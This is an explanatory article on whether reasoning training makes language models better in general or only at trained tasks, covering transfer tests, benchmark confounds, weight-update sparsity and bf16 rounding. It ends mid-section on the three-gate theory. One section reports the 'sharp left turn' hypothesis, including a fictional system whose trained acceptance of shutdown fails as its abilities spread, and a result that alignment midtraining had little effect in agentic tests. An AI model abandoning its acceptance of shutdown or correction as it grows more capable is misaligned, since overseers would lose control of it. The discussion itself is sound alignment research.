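# Changes inside a language model after reasoning training as evidence of general or narrow gains

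## What is a general gain, and why look inside the model for it?

Reasoning training is further training that makes a large language model solve problems by writing out intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this training raised a DeepSeek model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. After such a rise, the model may reason better in general, or it may have become better at competition mathematics and little else. To find out, researchers can test it on kinds of problem that its training left out. They can also compare the model's internals before and after training, though how much this adds to the behavioural tests is still unsettled.

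### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Its weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine this computation. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards they stay the same for every text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a text, so they differ from one text to another. A researcher can therefore compare the weights of two models without running either of them, but comparing activations requires choosing texts to run the models on, and the result depends on that choice.

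Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers communicate. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as a fixed code for that token. Each layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in. After *L* layers the vector is simply a sum:

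x_L = x_0 + (output of layer 1) + (output of layer 2) + … + (output of layer L)

Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Changing the weights of one early layer can therefore alter the input of every layer above it, even if the weights of those layers stay the same.

### Two kinds of reasoning training

Both kinds of training start from a base model, meaning the model before the training step under study. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce worked solutions from another source, often a stronger model. At each point in a solution, training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier DeepSeek report, describes SFT on 776,000 mathematical examples, each a problem with its solution.

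In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from worked solutions, and it is rewarded for correct ones. The training text is therefore on-policy, meaning that the model being trained produced it. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models commonly used a reward model, a second network that scores answers and is often trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function, such as a program that compares the final answer with the known one or runs the model's code against test cases.

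A common algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. One step of it is easy to follow by hand. Take a mathematics problem with a known answer and let the model write 16 attempts, the number that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its model trained by reinforcement learning alone. Score them with the simplest rule, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out: 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else. Each attempt then receives an "advantage", its reward measured against the rest of the group:

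A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in correct attempts more probable and those in wrong attempts less probable. GRPO gives no further credit once a probability has moved past a set ratio from its old value, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty can be a loose limit in practice. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

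With GRPO and this reward, the model learns only from problems that it already solves some of the time, because if all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean. When the reward comes only at the end, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Training then makes a sound deduction in a successful answer more probable, but also the phrasing around it and any habit of layout or length that tends to accompany success. We can't tell from the rise in score which of these changes caused it.

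### General and narrow gains

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, only on mathematics. They used 48,000 problems, then tested the model on coding, knowledge and planning as well as mathematics. A model trained this way normally improves at mathematics. The gain is general if the model also improves at logic puzzles and writing code, which it did not practise, and narrow if its scores on those tasks stay the same or fall.

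Most real cases will fall somewhere between a fully general gain and a fully narrow one. A gain can be called general only across the domains that somebody has tested, and programming is closer to algebra than drafting a contract is. R1-Zero's training covered mathematics, code and logic, but DeepSeek judged that it was narrowly focused on reasoning tasks and left the model limited at writing and open-domain questions.

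A high score on the trained task does not indicate how general the gain is. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) compared SFT on correct proofs with reinforcement learning on ScaleLogic, a family of synthetic logic problems, using the same number of training sequences for each. SFT scored higher on held-out problems of the same kind (97.30% against 90.30%), but only the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to other benchmarks. The same experiment included two reinforcement learning runs with rewards unrelated to correctness. Those models scored 37.43% and 32.17% on the logic task, close to the base model's 34.35%, and showed no transfer. This makes it unlikely that the reinforcement learning procedure, apart from what it rewarded, produced the wider improvement.

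Reinforcement learning does not always give general gains. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on any of four domains raised mathematics scores, but logic and puzzle scores barely changed without training in those domains.

Even a clear result on new domains shows only that scores changed. A model's logic score may rise after mathematics training because the model draws inferences more reliably, or because it now writes longer answers or puts them in the form that the grading program expects. These explanations lead to different predictions about untested domains. The main reason to look inside the model is to identify the part that produces the gain. If researchers could do this and show that the model uses the same part in both mathematics and logic, they would have some grounds for expecting improvement wherever else the model relies on it.

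### The sharp left turn as a motive

The distinction also matters to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that at some point an AI system's capabilities will begin to generalise far beyond its training, and that its alignment will fail to generalise with them. He called this the "sharp left turn". Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment theory non-profit, reasoned that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so they all push a system towards one shared core of competence. He described what the system uses that competence for as a "free parameter", and saw no comparably strong pull towards the goals that developers want.

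He illustrates this with a fictional team, OpenMind, which successfully trains a system in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions correctly. When the system's abilities then spread to new domains, its trained acceptance of shutdown fails, but its trained skill at avoiding reasoning errors persists.

The hypothesis is contested. Steven Byrnes's review of the dispute, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities because a system with a robust motivation to be helpful can apply it in many kinds of situation. The main question is whether training produces a motivation robust enough to survive large changes in what the system knows and can do. In the discussion beneath the review, Byrnes added that the sharp left turn had not happened yet and that observing the models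 available then could not settle the argument. He uses the term to mean the arrival of open-ended autonomous learning. By that definition, a language model that trains on mathematics and gets better at logic has shown at most one ingredient of a sharp left turn.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports early experiments that added documents about aligned or misaligned AI to a model's training before reinforcement learning. The documents affected behaviour in tests close to the training material, but in tests where the model acted as an agent, the models were indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the documents. This fits the worry that alignment training has less effect in situations less like the training material, though it concerns only one method. Soares also predicts that capabilities do not weaken in the same way, which this result does not address.

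An experiment that imitates a sharp left turn on a small scale has to broaden the model's abilities and show that it has done so. Suppose researchers train a model to refuse certain requests, then give it reasoning training on mathematics, and then check the refusals. If the mathematical gain was narrow, neither outcome would be much evidence for or against the hypothesis. Intact refusals would show only that training on mathematics doesn't disrupt them. Broken refusals could be the result of ordinary forgetting, in which new training overwrites old behaviour. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* partly attributes SFT's failure to transfer to this kind of forgetting.

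### Three kinds of internal claim

Claims about what reasoning training does inside a model differ in strength. The weakest are about how much changed. For example, *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning updated only 5% to 30% of a model's weights and left the rest effectively unchanged. Stronger claims identify which parts changed. The same paper finds that the sets of updated weights from runs with different training data overlap more than chance would predict. Other claims about location concern activations. Some of these come from crosscoders, which are learned dictionaries that list features two models share and show how strongly each model uses them. The strongest claims are that the changed parts cause the gain, and that they do so in several domains.

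The size of a change in a model's weights implies little about its effect. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the model would behave exactly as before. Almost every weight would be different. Training is unlikely to produce such an exact rotation, but the example proves that a large change in weights need not change the model's abilities. A small change can also have a large effect, because an early layer's output passes to all the later ones and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A slight increase in the tendency to stop and recheck a step could therefore redirect an answer thousands of tokens long.

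The location of the changes is more informative, but it still doesn't establish that a gain is general. If mathematics training and code training change many of the same weights, one may have raised a weight that the other lowered, and a list of changed weights wouldn't show this. The overlap may also arise because those weights are the easiest to change in that base model, whatever the training data. Activations are similarly ambiguous, because a component that is active on both mathematics and logic problems after training may have been active on both before, and training may have changed it in a way that helps only with mathematics.

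To support a causal claim, researchers have to intervene on the model. The simplest way is to reset the changed part to its state in the base model, leave the rest as trained, and measure the scores again. For example, a base model might score 40 on mathematics and 30 on logic, then 60 and 45 after mathematics training. If resetting the part lowers the scores to 42 and 32, most of the gain in both domains depends on that part. If the scores are 42 and 45, most of the mathematics gain depends on it, but the logic gain has another source. If both scores fall to near zero, the reset has broken something the whole model relies on, and the test can't show whether the gain depends on that part.

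This reading depends on the base model's scores, because a part can be necessary for reasoning without contributing to the improvement. A reset can also mislead because the remaining weights changed together with the part, and a mismatch between old and new weights may itself lower the scores. A useful check is the reverse experiment, which involves copying the changed part into the base model and seeing whether the scores rise in both domains.

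## What do transfer tests show, and what do they leave open?

In a transfer test, researchers train a model on one domain, score it on others before and after, and subtract:

transfer from A to B = score on B after training on A − score on B before training

If they repeat this with each domain in turn as the training set, they get a grid showing which domains help which. *When Domains Interact* contains such a grid for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. Its researchers ran GRPO four times from the same starting point, each time on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who is lying, and the puzzle set covered 36 other types of task. For mathematics they tested on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and for science on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The gains, in percentage points, were:

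| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Logic training raised the logic score from 21.14% to 97.70%, though the paper elsewhere gives 88.1% for the model trained only on logic. No other training raised the score above 33%. Puzzle scores began near 2% and stayed below 7% without puzzle training. Training on logic problems raised mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. Small differences between scores mean little, because the first mathematics score already varied by 5.4 points between runs at step 1.

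The logic run therefore looks general if the outside test is mathematics and narrow if it is puzzles. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split across six domains in two larger Qwen models. Mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, but logic, table-reading and predicting a program's output needed training in the same domain. Both papers suggest that the base models saw a lot of mathematics and few logic puzzles in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out mathematical ability they already have. If so, an improvement in mathematics after logic training is weak evidence that the training taught something general.

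The result also depends on what the model has already learned. In *When Domains Interact*, mathematics training raised the science score by 9 points when the model was untrained, but lowered it by 12.9 points when the model had just been trained on science.

### Different models, different outcomes

The mathematics experiment in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* included a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, which was trained on the same problems as Qwen3-14B-Base. On 8 of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. On a planning benchmark, for example, Qwen rose from 54.3% to 66.1% and Gemma fell from 69.3% to 65.0%. On a test of calling software tools, Qwen fell by 8.2 points and Gemma rose by 9.3. On two of the eight benchmarks, at least one model's change was smaller than a point and could easily be noise.

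This comparison is limited because Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through instruction training and gained little even in mathematics (80.9% to 82.9% on MATH500, compared with 75.5% to 87.4% for Qwen). Its results outside mathematics may reflect the side effects of further training more than how a large gain in mathematics transfers to other tasks. Still, they show that the training data alone doesn't determine transfer.

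*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 open models, trained by reinforcement learning and already released by other groups, with the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the domains that the training covered and fell by 3.19 points elsewhere. Individual models varied widely. One 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30.12 points in its own domain and lost 23.31 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained about 25 points both inside and outside it. Eight of the 18 models lost accuracy even in their own domains, so they had no gain to transfer.

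Hu and colleagues therefore also ran a controlled experiment. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and, in each run, trained it with GRPO on 40,000 problems from a single domain. Training on mathematics raised the mathematics score by 3.13 points and lowered the score in other domains by 1.81. The score for other domains combined programming, where the model improved, with questions on subjects such as medicine, law and finance, where it got worse. Training on non-mathematical knowledge questions raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on the knowledge benchmarks, so here too mathematics was easy to improve by training on other subjects.

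When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 outside it, both statistically significant. They emphasise that the gap between the two changes is about five points for either model, and conclude that limited transfer is inherent to this kind of training. The gap does seem stable, but scores outside mathematics rose for Llama and fell for the other model, so the gap alone doesn't determine whether training on mathematics helps or harms other domains.

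### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than SFT?

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, which compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) on two tasks whose rules changed between training and testing. In a card game, the model had to combine four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through a city, answering with compass points in training and with "left" and "right" in the test. Under the new navigation rule, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT reduced it to 1.3%. In the card game, RL raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while SFT reduced it to 3.4%.

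These tests change a rule within one task, which is a smaller step than going from mathematics to law. The fall to 1.3% would fit a model that keeps naming compass points regardless of its instructions. Chu and colleagues also began reinforcement learning from a model that had already had some SFT, which it needed to keep its output format stable. Their experiment therefore compares adding reinforcement learning with adding more SFT. Huan and colleagues (2025) later reported a similar advantage for reinforcement learning after training on mathematics.

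Two papers from 2026 attribute much of the gap to how researchers ran the SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw the usual large gain in mathematics and mixed results elsewhere. They then continued to eight passes. Scores on several benchmarks outside mathematics fell at first, then recovered and exceeded the base model's scores. By the end, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the score on GPQA from 44.1% to 63.3%.

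Repetition helped even when the number of updates was held at 640. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Data quality and the base model also mattered. Poorer solutions lowered the programming score to 20.4%. Long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised Qwen3-14B-Base from 14.7% to 41.7% on the 2024 AIME, but raised InternLM2.5-20B-Base, a larger but weaker model, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

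Training length may explain a conflict between two of these papers. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also reports SFT on Qwen3-14B-Base, with mathematics solutions from the same teacher model that Ren and colleagues used, but the model's LiveCodeBench score fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. That run made one and a half passes through 40,000 examples, or roughly 120 updates, compared with 640 for Ren and colleagues. A run that stopped during the early dip would show a similar drop, but the problems and test settings differed too, so length isn't the only possible cause.

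Ren and colleagues show that SFT can give wide gains. Whether it can match reinforcement learning is a separate question, which Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, took up with Qwen2.5-7B. They point out that earlier comparisons gave both methods the same problems but not the same number of solutions. Their reinforcement learning run generated eight attempts at each problem, while SFT normally sees one correct solution. They enlarged the SFT data in stages:

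- With one correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all, SFT matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on twelve other reasoning benchmarks.
- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, it came close on those benchmarks too.
- With the incorrect attempts added, about 138,000 in all, it did about as well as reinforcement learning.

The best mixture did better than reinforcement learning, although 90% of it came from the model that reinforcement learning had already trained. This is good evidence that SFT can pass on a general gain once a suitable source exists, but it doesn't show that SFT could have produced the gain without the reinforcement learning run. The slogan now looks too strong as a claim about the two algorithms. It is more accurate as a description of common practice, in which SFT uses fewer solutions, written by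 a different model.

### Grading tests by their distance from training

Most transfer tests sort problems by whether they fall inside or outside the training domain. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use five levels of distance instead. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 64 competitive programming problems and built test problems that share progressively less with those 64.

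They also deal with a problem in comparing methods. A model that has fitted its training problems better will often do better on similar ones as well, so a comparison of finished models mixes up how much each has learned with how far the learning spreads. Zhang and colleagues saved copies of the models during training and compared an SFT copy with a reinforcement learning copy that solved about the same share of the training problems. They call this matched memorisation. At a match of about 60%, the percentages solved were:

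| Level | Test problem | Base | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | The training problem itself, in Python | 26 | 61 | 60 |
| D1 | The same problem, solved in C++ | 24 | 41 | 54 |
| D2 | The same task under a new story | 29 | 31 | 38 |
| D3 | A different problem of the same algorithmic type | 24 | 19 | 33 |
| D4 | A programming problem chosen without regard to type | 22 | 22 | 35 |

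The SFT gain had almost disappeared by D2, where only the story changed. SFT had made the model better at choosing the right kind of algorithm on the original problems, but most of that improvement disappeared when the wording changed. The gain from reinforcement learning shrank with distance but was still present at the farthest level. It was no smaller on problems chosen without regard to type (13 points) than on problems of the same type (9 points). This suggests that the model carried over something useful for programming problems in general, rather than knowledge of particular algorithms.

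The results for the levels furthest from the training data are the least certain. When the team used 256 training problems instead of 64, reinforcement learning kept its lead at D1 and a smaller lead at D2, but the methods converged at D3 and D4, as they also did on a Llama-based model. All five levels are competitive programming, so even D4 is much closer to the training data than a legal question would be.

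At least part of the advantage of reinforcement learning seems to come from its on-policy data. When the researchers ran SFT on the model's own correct answers instead of reference solutions, the model kept more of its gain from D2 to D4. Its C++ failed to compile 6.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% after SFT on reference solutions and 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues similarly found that solutions from a model close to the one being trained transfer better than those from a stronger but different model.

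### What a change in score cannot settle

A gain may come from contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the pretraining data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it reproduced the rest for more than half of them. Subtracting the base model's score doesn't remove this problem, since training may make a model better at retrieving an answer it has already seen. The check covers Qwen2.5 models, so it doesn't directly discredit the results on Qwen3. But this evidence of contamination is in mathematics, the domain that improves most readily in transfer tests.

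Answer formatting is another possible cause. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing should give about 25%. In *When Domains Interact*, Qwen3-4B-Base scored between 8% and 11% at the start, and 19.61% after mathematics training. The starting score is so far below chance that the grading program probably couldn't extract a valid answer from many of the responses. Some of the 9-point "transfer" to science may therefore come from the model learning to format its answers correctly.

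The same problem affects the comparison by Hou and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with up to ten options per question, their base model scored 9.2%, the reinforcement learning model 45.7%, and one SFT model 1.1%. This benchmark alone accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the twelve-benchmark average.

Formatting can also hide an ability. In one example from *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the trained Qwen model made the same correct tool call as the base model, but then simulated further steps and repeated the call, and the grader marked the answer wrong. To limit such effects, Cheng and colleagues continued each run until its scores levelled off, so that the model would have finished learning to follow the instructions. They also repeated the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model that followed instructions better from the start.

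Training also changes the length of answers. A longer answer gives a model more computation to spend on a problem, so its score can rise without any single step becoming more reliable. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lengthened answers in mathematics and science but shortened them in code, logic and table-reading, so length can't explain every gain. In Ren and colleagues' SFT runs, answers tended to be longest when performance was weakest. Long answers can also exceed a test's limit. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* allowed 4,096 tokens on one science benchmark, where Qwen's score fell from 42.2% to 0.0% after SFT and Gemma's fell from 36.7% to 0.0%. It is more likely that the answers were cut off or unreadable than that both models had lost all their knowledge of science.

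The measured effect of training can also depend on the choice of benchmark, because a single benchmark can represent its domain badly. When Cheng and colleagues trained on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixed set, the score was 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of easy programming tasks, but only 0.4 points lower on the more difficult LiveCodeBench. Losses can also occur outside the tested domains. Ren and colleagues found that the SFT that improved reasoning widely also made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, which a test of reasoning alone would not have shown.

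Finally, different changes inside a model can produce the same score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* proposes a simple account in which answering has two stages, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Suppose a model chooses a workable strategy 50% of the time and then carries it out correctly 60% of the time, so it solves 30% of problems. Training could bring that to 48% either by raising the rate of workable choices to 80% or by raising the rate of correct execution to 96%. More reliable execution could help much more widely than a preference for certain strategies, which helps only in domains where those strategies work and can do harm elsewhere by crowding out strategies that would work.

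To see which of these had happened, the researchers collected 16 written solutions from Qwen3-14B-Base to each of 240 questions, both before and after mathematics training, and had another language model sort them by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests a change in the first stage. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Those strategies may have been new, or the base model may have used them too rarely for them to appear in 16 attempts. The analysis also relies on the models' written solutions, which may not match how they reached their answers.

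## Does reinforcement learning change only a small part of the weights?

Comparing a model's weights before and after training is one way to investigate why its score improved. The simplest comparison counts how many weights changed. If reinforcement learning changed only a small part of the network, that part would be the obvious place to look for the source of the gain.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* defines update sparsity as the share of weights that training leaves unchanged:

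sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that changed) / (total number of weights)

The researchers compared publicly released models with the models they started from, counting a weight as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 0.00001. In the ten models trained by reinforcement learning, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86.0% of its weights unchanged, even though its training ran for about 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

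The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly. Six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of better and worse answers, through methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO). The other four, which learned from answers they generated during training, had sparsity ranging from 68.5% to 86.0%.

The changes were spread across the layers. In the two models the researchers examined layer by layer, nearly every weight matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the input to each layer and hardly changed.

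The researchers also measured the rank of the changes, meaning the number of independent directions in which a matrix of changes acts. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition of low rank. In four models trained without the low-rank restriction, the changes averaged more than 99% of the highest possible rank. High rank does not mean that the training taught something complex. Changing every weight on the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, for example, alters only one weight in 4,096, but the change has full rank. Changes scattered over a fifth of a matrix would almost always have full rank too.

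### Retraining only the changed weights

The researchers tested whether the changed weights were enough to produce the gain. They recorded which weights changed in a full training run, then repeated the run from the same starting model with the same data and settings, updating only those weights.

One restricted run used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also scores intermediate steps, and another used DPO. The restricted PRIME model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the full run. The restricted DPO model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the full run. The difference on MATH500 is 12 problems out of 500, so it is safer to call the result a tie than an improvement.

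The restricted and full runs also ended with similar weights, with 90.5% equal for PRIME and 94.0% for DPO. But much of this agreement is automatic, because the restricted run froze every weight outside the subnetwork, and those were the weights the full run hadn't changed. If these runs were about as sparse as the released PRIME and DPO models (77% and 81%), only about 60% to 70% of the weights inside the subnetwork reached the same values.

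With a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, all the weights matched. This is a weak test, because the starting model might also look almost identical to the trained one at that tolerance. The learning rate sets the size of a typical step, and both methods used a rate of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a weight would have to take about 200 steps in one direction to move by 10⁻⁴.

The experiment shows that updating only the weights that a full run changed is enough to match that run's score. An equally large random set of weights might do as well, so the result doesn't show that those weights are special.

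### On-policy data as an explanation

The penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy had little effect on the sparsity. In a GRPO run with the penalty, 69.8% of weights were unchanged, compared with 68.8% in a run without it.

The training data seemed to matter much more. In rejection sampling, a model writes several answers to each problem and a filter keeps the correct ones. When the researchers used SFT to train a model on its own filtered answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. In a released model trained with repeated rounds of this procedure, 69.4% did. DPO on data unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. The researchers concluded that weights stay the same mainly because the training text is close to what the model would produce, whether the algorithm is SFT or reinforcement learning.

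This fits the behavioural evidence that SFT transfers better when a model learns from its own correct answers. But several of these comparisons use released models, which may differ in learning rate and number of training steps as well as in data. Later work suggests that those differences strongly affect the count of changed weights because of how computers store weights.

### How rounding hides small updates

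Language models commonly store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format. It has seven bits for the fractional part of a number, which allows 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the weight. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the spacing near a weight w as:

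spacing = 2^(e − 7), where e is log₂|w| rounded down to a whole number

A weight near 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016) and 2⁻⁵ (about 0.031), so e is −6 and the spacing is 2⁻¹³, or about 0.000122. The available values nearby are 0.01990, 0.02002 and 0.02014. If the weight starts at 0.02002, rounding to the nearest value discards any change smaller than half the spacing, which is 2⁻¹⁴ or about 6.1 × 10⁻⁵.

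Typical updates are much smaller than that. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses Adam or its variant AdamW as the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. A weight's gradient indicates how the objective would respond to a change in that weight. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far in one step as a weight with a large one. The usual distance is close to the learning rate. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the weight near 0.02 needs about 61 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes.

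The number of steps depends heavily on the size of the weight:

| Weight near | bf16 spacing | Change needed | Steps of 10⁻⁶ in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 |
| 0.002 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 |
| 0.02 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 61 |
| 1.5 | 7.8 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | about 3,900 |

Training preserves these small steps because the optimizer normally keeps its own copy of the weights in a 32-bit format (fp32). Near 0.02, fp32 values are about 2 × 10⁻⁹ apart, so a step of 10⁻⁶ crosses hundreds of them. The training program adds each update to the fp32 copy, then rounds the result to bf16 for the model to compute with. After 50 steps in one direction, the fp32 weight has changed 50 times but still rounds to the same bf16 value. A few steps later, it rounds to the next one. Comparing two released bf16 models therefore shows only the changes that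 altered the rounded values.

This may also explain why the layer normalisation weights hardly changed. They are often much larger than other weights, so they would need far more steps to reach the next bf16 value.

The example also shows that a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ hides real changes in the small weights that are most likely to change, because neighbouring bf16 values below about 0.002 are less than 10⁻⁵ apart. The appendix of *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* repeats the count with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. One model's sparsity falls from 80.8% to 52.5%, and the sparsest model's falls from 96.0% to 71.8%. The sparsity of DeepSeekMath's reinforcement learning model barely changes, from 68.5% to 68.1%.

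*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang et al., 2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, which counts a weight as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value is exactly the same. In 12 models trained by reinforcement learning, between 36.3% and 91.7% of weights were unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% in three models trained by SFT. By this better measure, reinforcement learning still changed a smaller share of the weights than SFT, but that share was not always small. It was more than 60% in the two models with the most changes, both of which were trained for a long time on a mixture that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles.

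### The same update in four number formats

If rounding causes the sparsity, raising the learning rate should make it disappear, because more updates would be large enough to reach the next bf16 value. When Zhu and colleagues tried this, the sparsity largely vanished. They also cite Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that the sparsity mostly vanished when the weights were stored in fp32.

In 2026, two groups measured how many weights change at individual training steps. Reinforcement learning often uses separate machines to update the model and to generate answers, and the groups wanted to avoid sending all the weights from one to the other, which is slow. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics. At each step, about 99% of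 the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same.

This conflicts with part of the original account. From saved copies of a PRIME run, the researchers inferred that about 72% of the weights were never updated and another 8% had updates that cancelled out. Saved bf16 copies can't show that a weight was never updated, because its fp32 value may have changed many times without changing its bf16 value.

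Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared number formats directly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and counted the weights that changed between one synchronisation and the next:

| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| fp32 (the optimizer's copy) | 99.46% |
| fp16 (16 bits, with finer spacing than bf16 at most sizes) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| fp8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

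The training was the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the format. Results were similar with four other training set-ups, including one in which the model worked as an agent. The changed weights were again widely scattered, and only about 5% to 6% of the weight tensors (the arrays that hold the weights) had no changed values at a given synchronisation.

These figures describe much shorter intervals than the earlier ones. A run can have a sparsity of 99% between neighbouring steps and 40% overall, because different weights change at different times. By the tenth synchronisation in the GRPO run, about 72% to 77% of the changed positions had changed before. Rounding should produce some repetition, because small weights can change at almost every step while large ones rarely do.

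### The three-gate theory

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding makes the sparsity visible, but argue that rounding isn't the root cause. Their "three-gate" theory combines a limit on how far each update moves the model, a tendency for updates to go in certain directions, and rounding.

The first gate is a small-step constraint. Because on-policy training only shifts the balance among answers that the model already produces, each update keeps its output probabilities close to their previous values. The usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If one step changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K, then for small steps:

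size of the weight change ≤ √(2K/μ), approximately

Here μ is a lower bound on how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, over the directions in which the update can move them. If the outputs are very sensitive, a small K allows only a small change in the weights. The argument does not require an explicit KL penalty, because GRPO and similar algorithms also limit how much credit a token can receive in a single update.

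The second gate affects the direction of weight changes. Any weight matrix can be split into components, and those that act most strongly on its input lie along its principal directions. According to the theory, reinforcement learning steers away from these directions and towards ones where changes disturb the pretrained model less. The third gate is rounding, which hides the small changes that remain in the places reinforcement learning favours less.

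Some of the evidence concerns whole matrices. In the models that the team examined, reinforcement learning barely rotated the principal directions and left the strengths of the components almost the same. SFT changed both considerably more. The theory relates the rotation to the size of the update:

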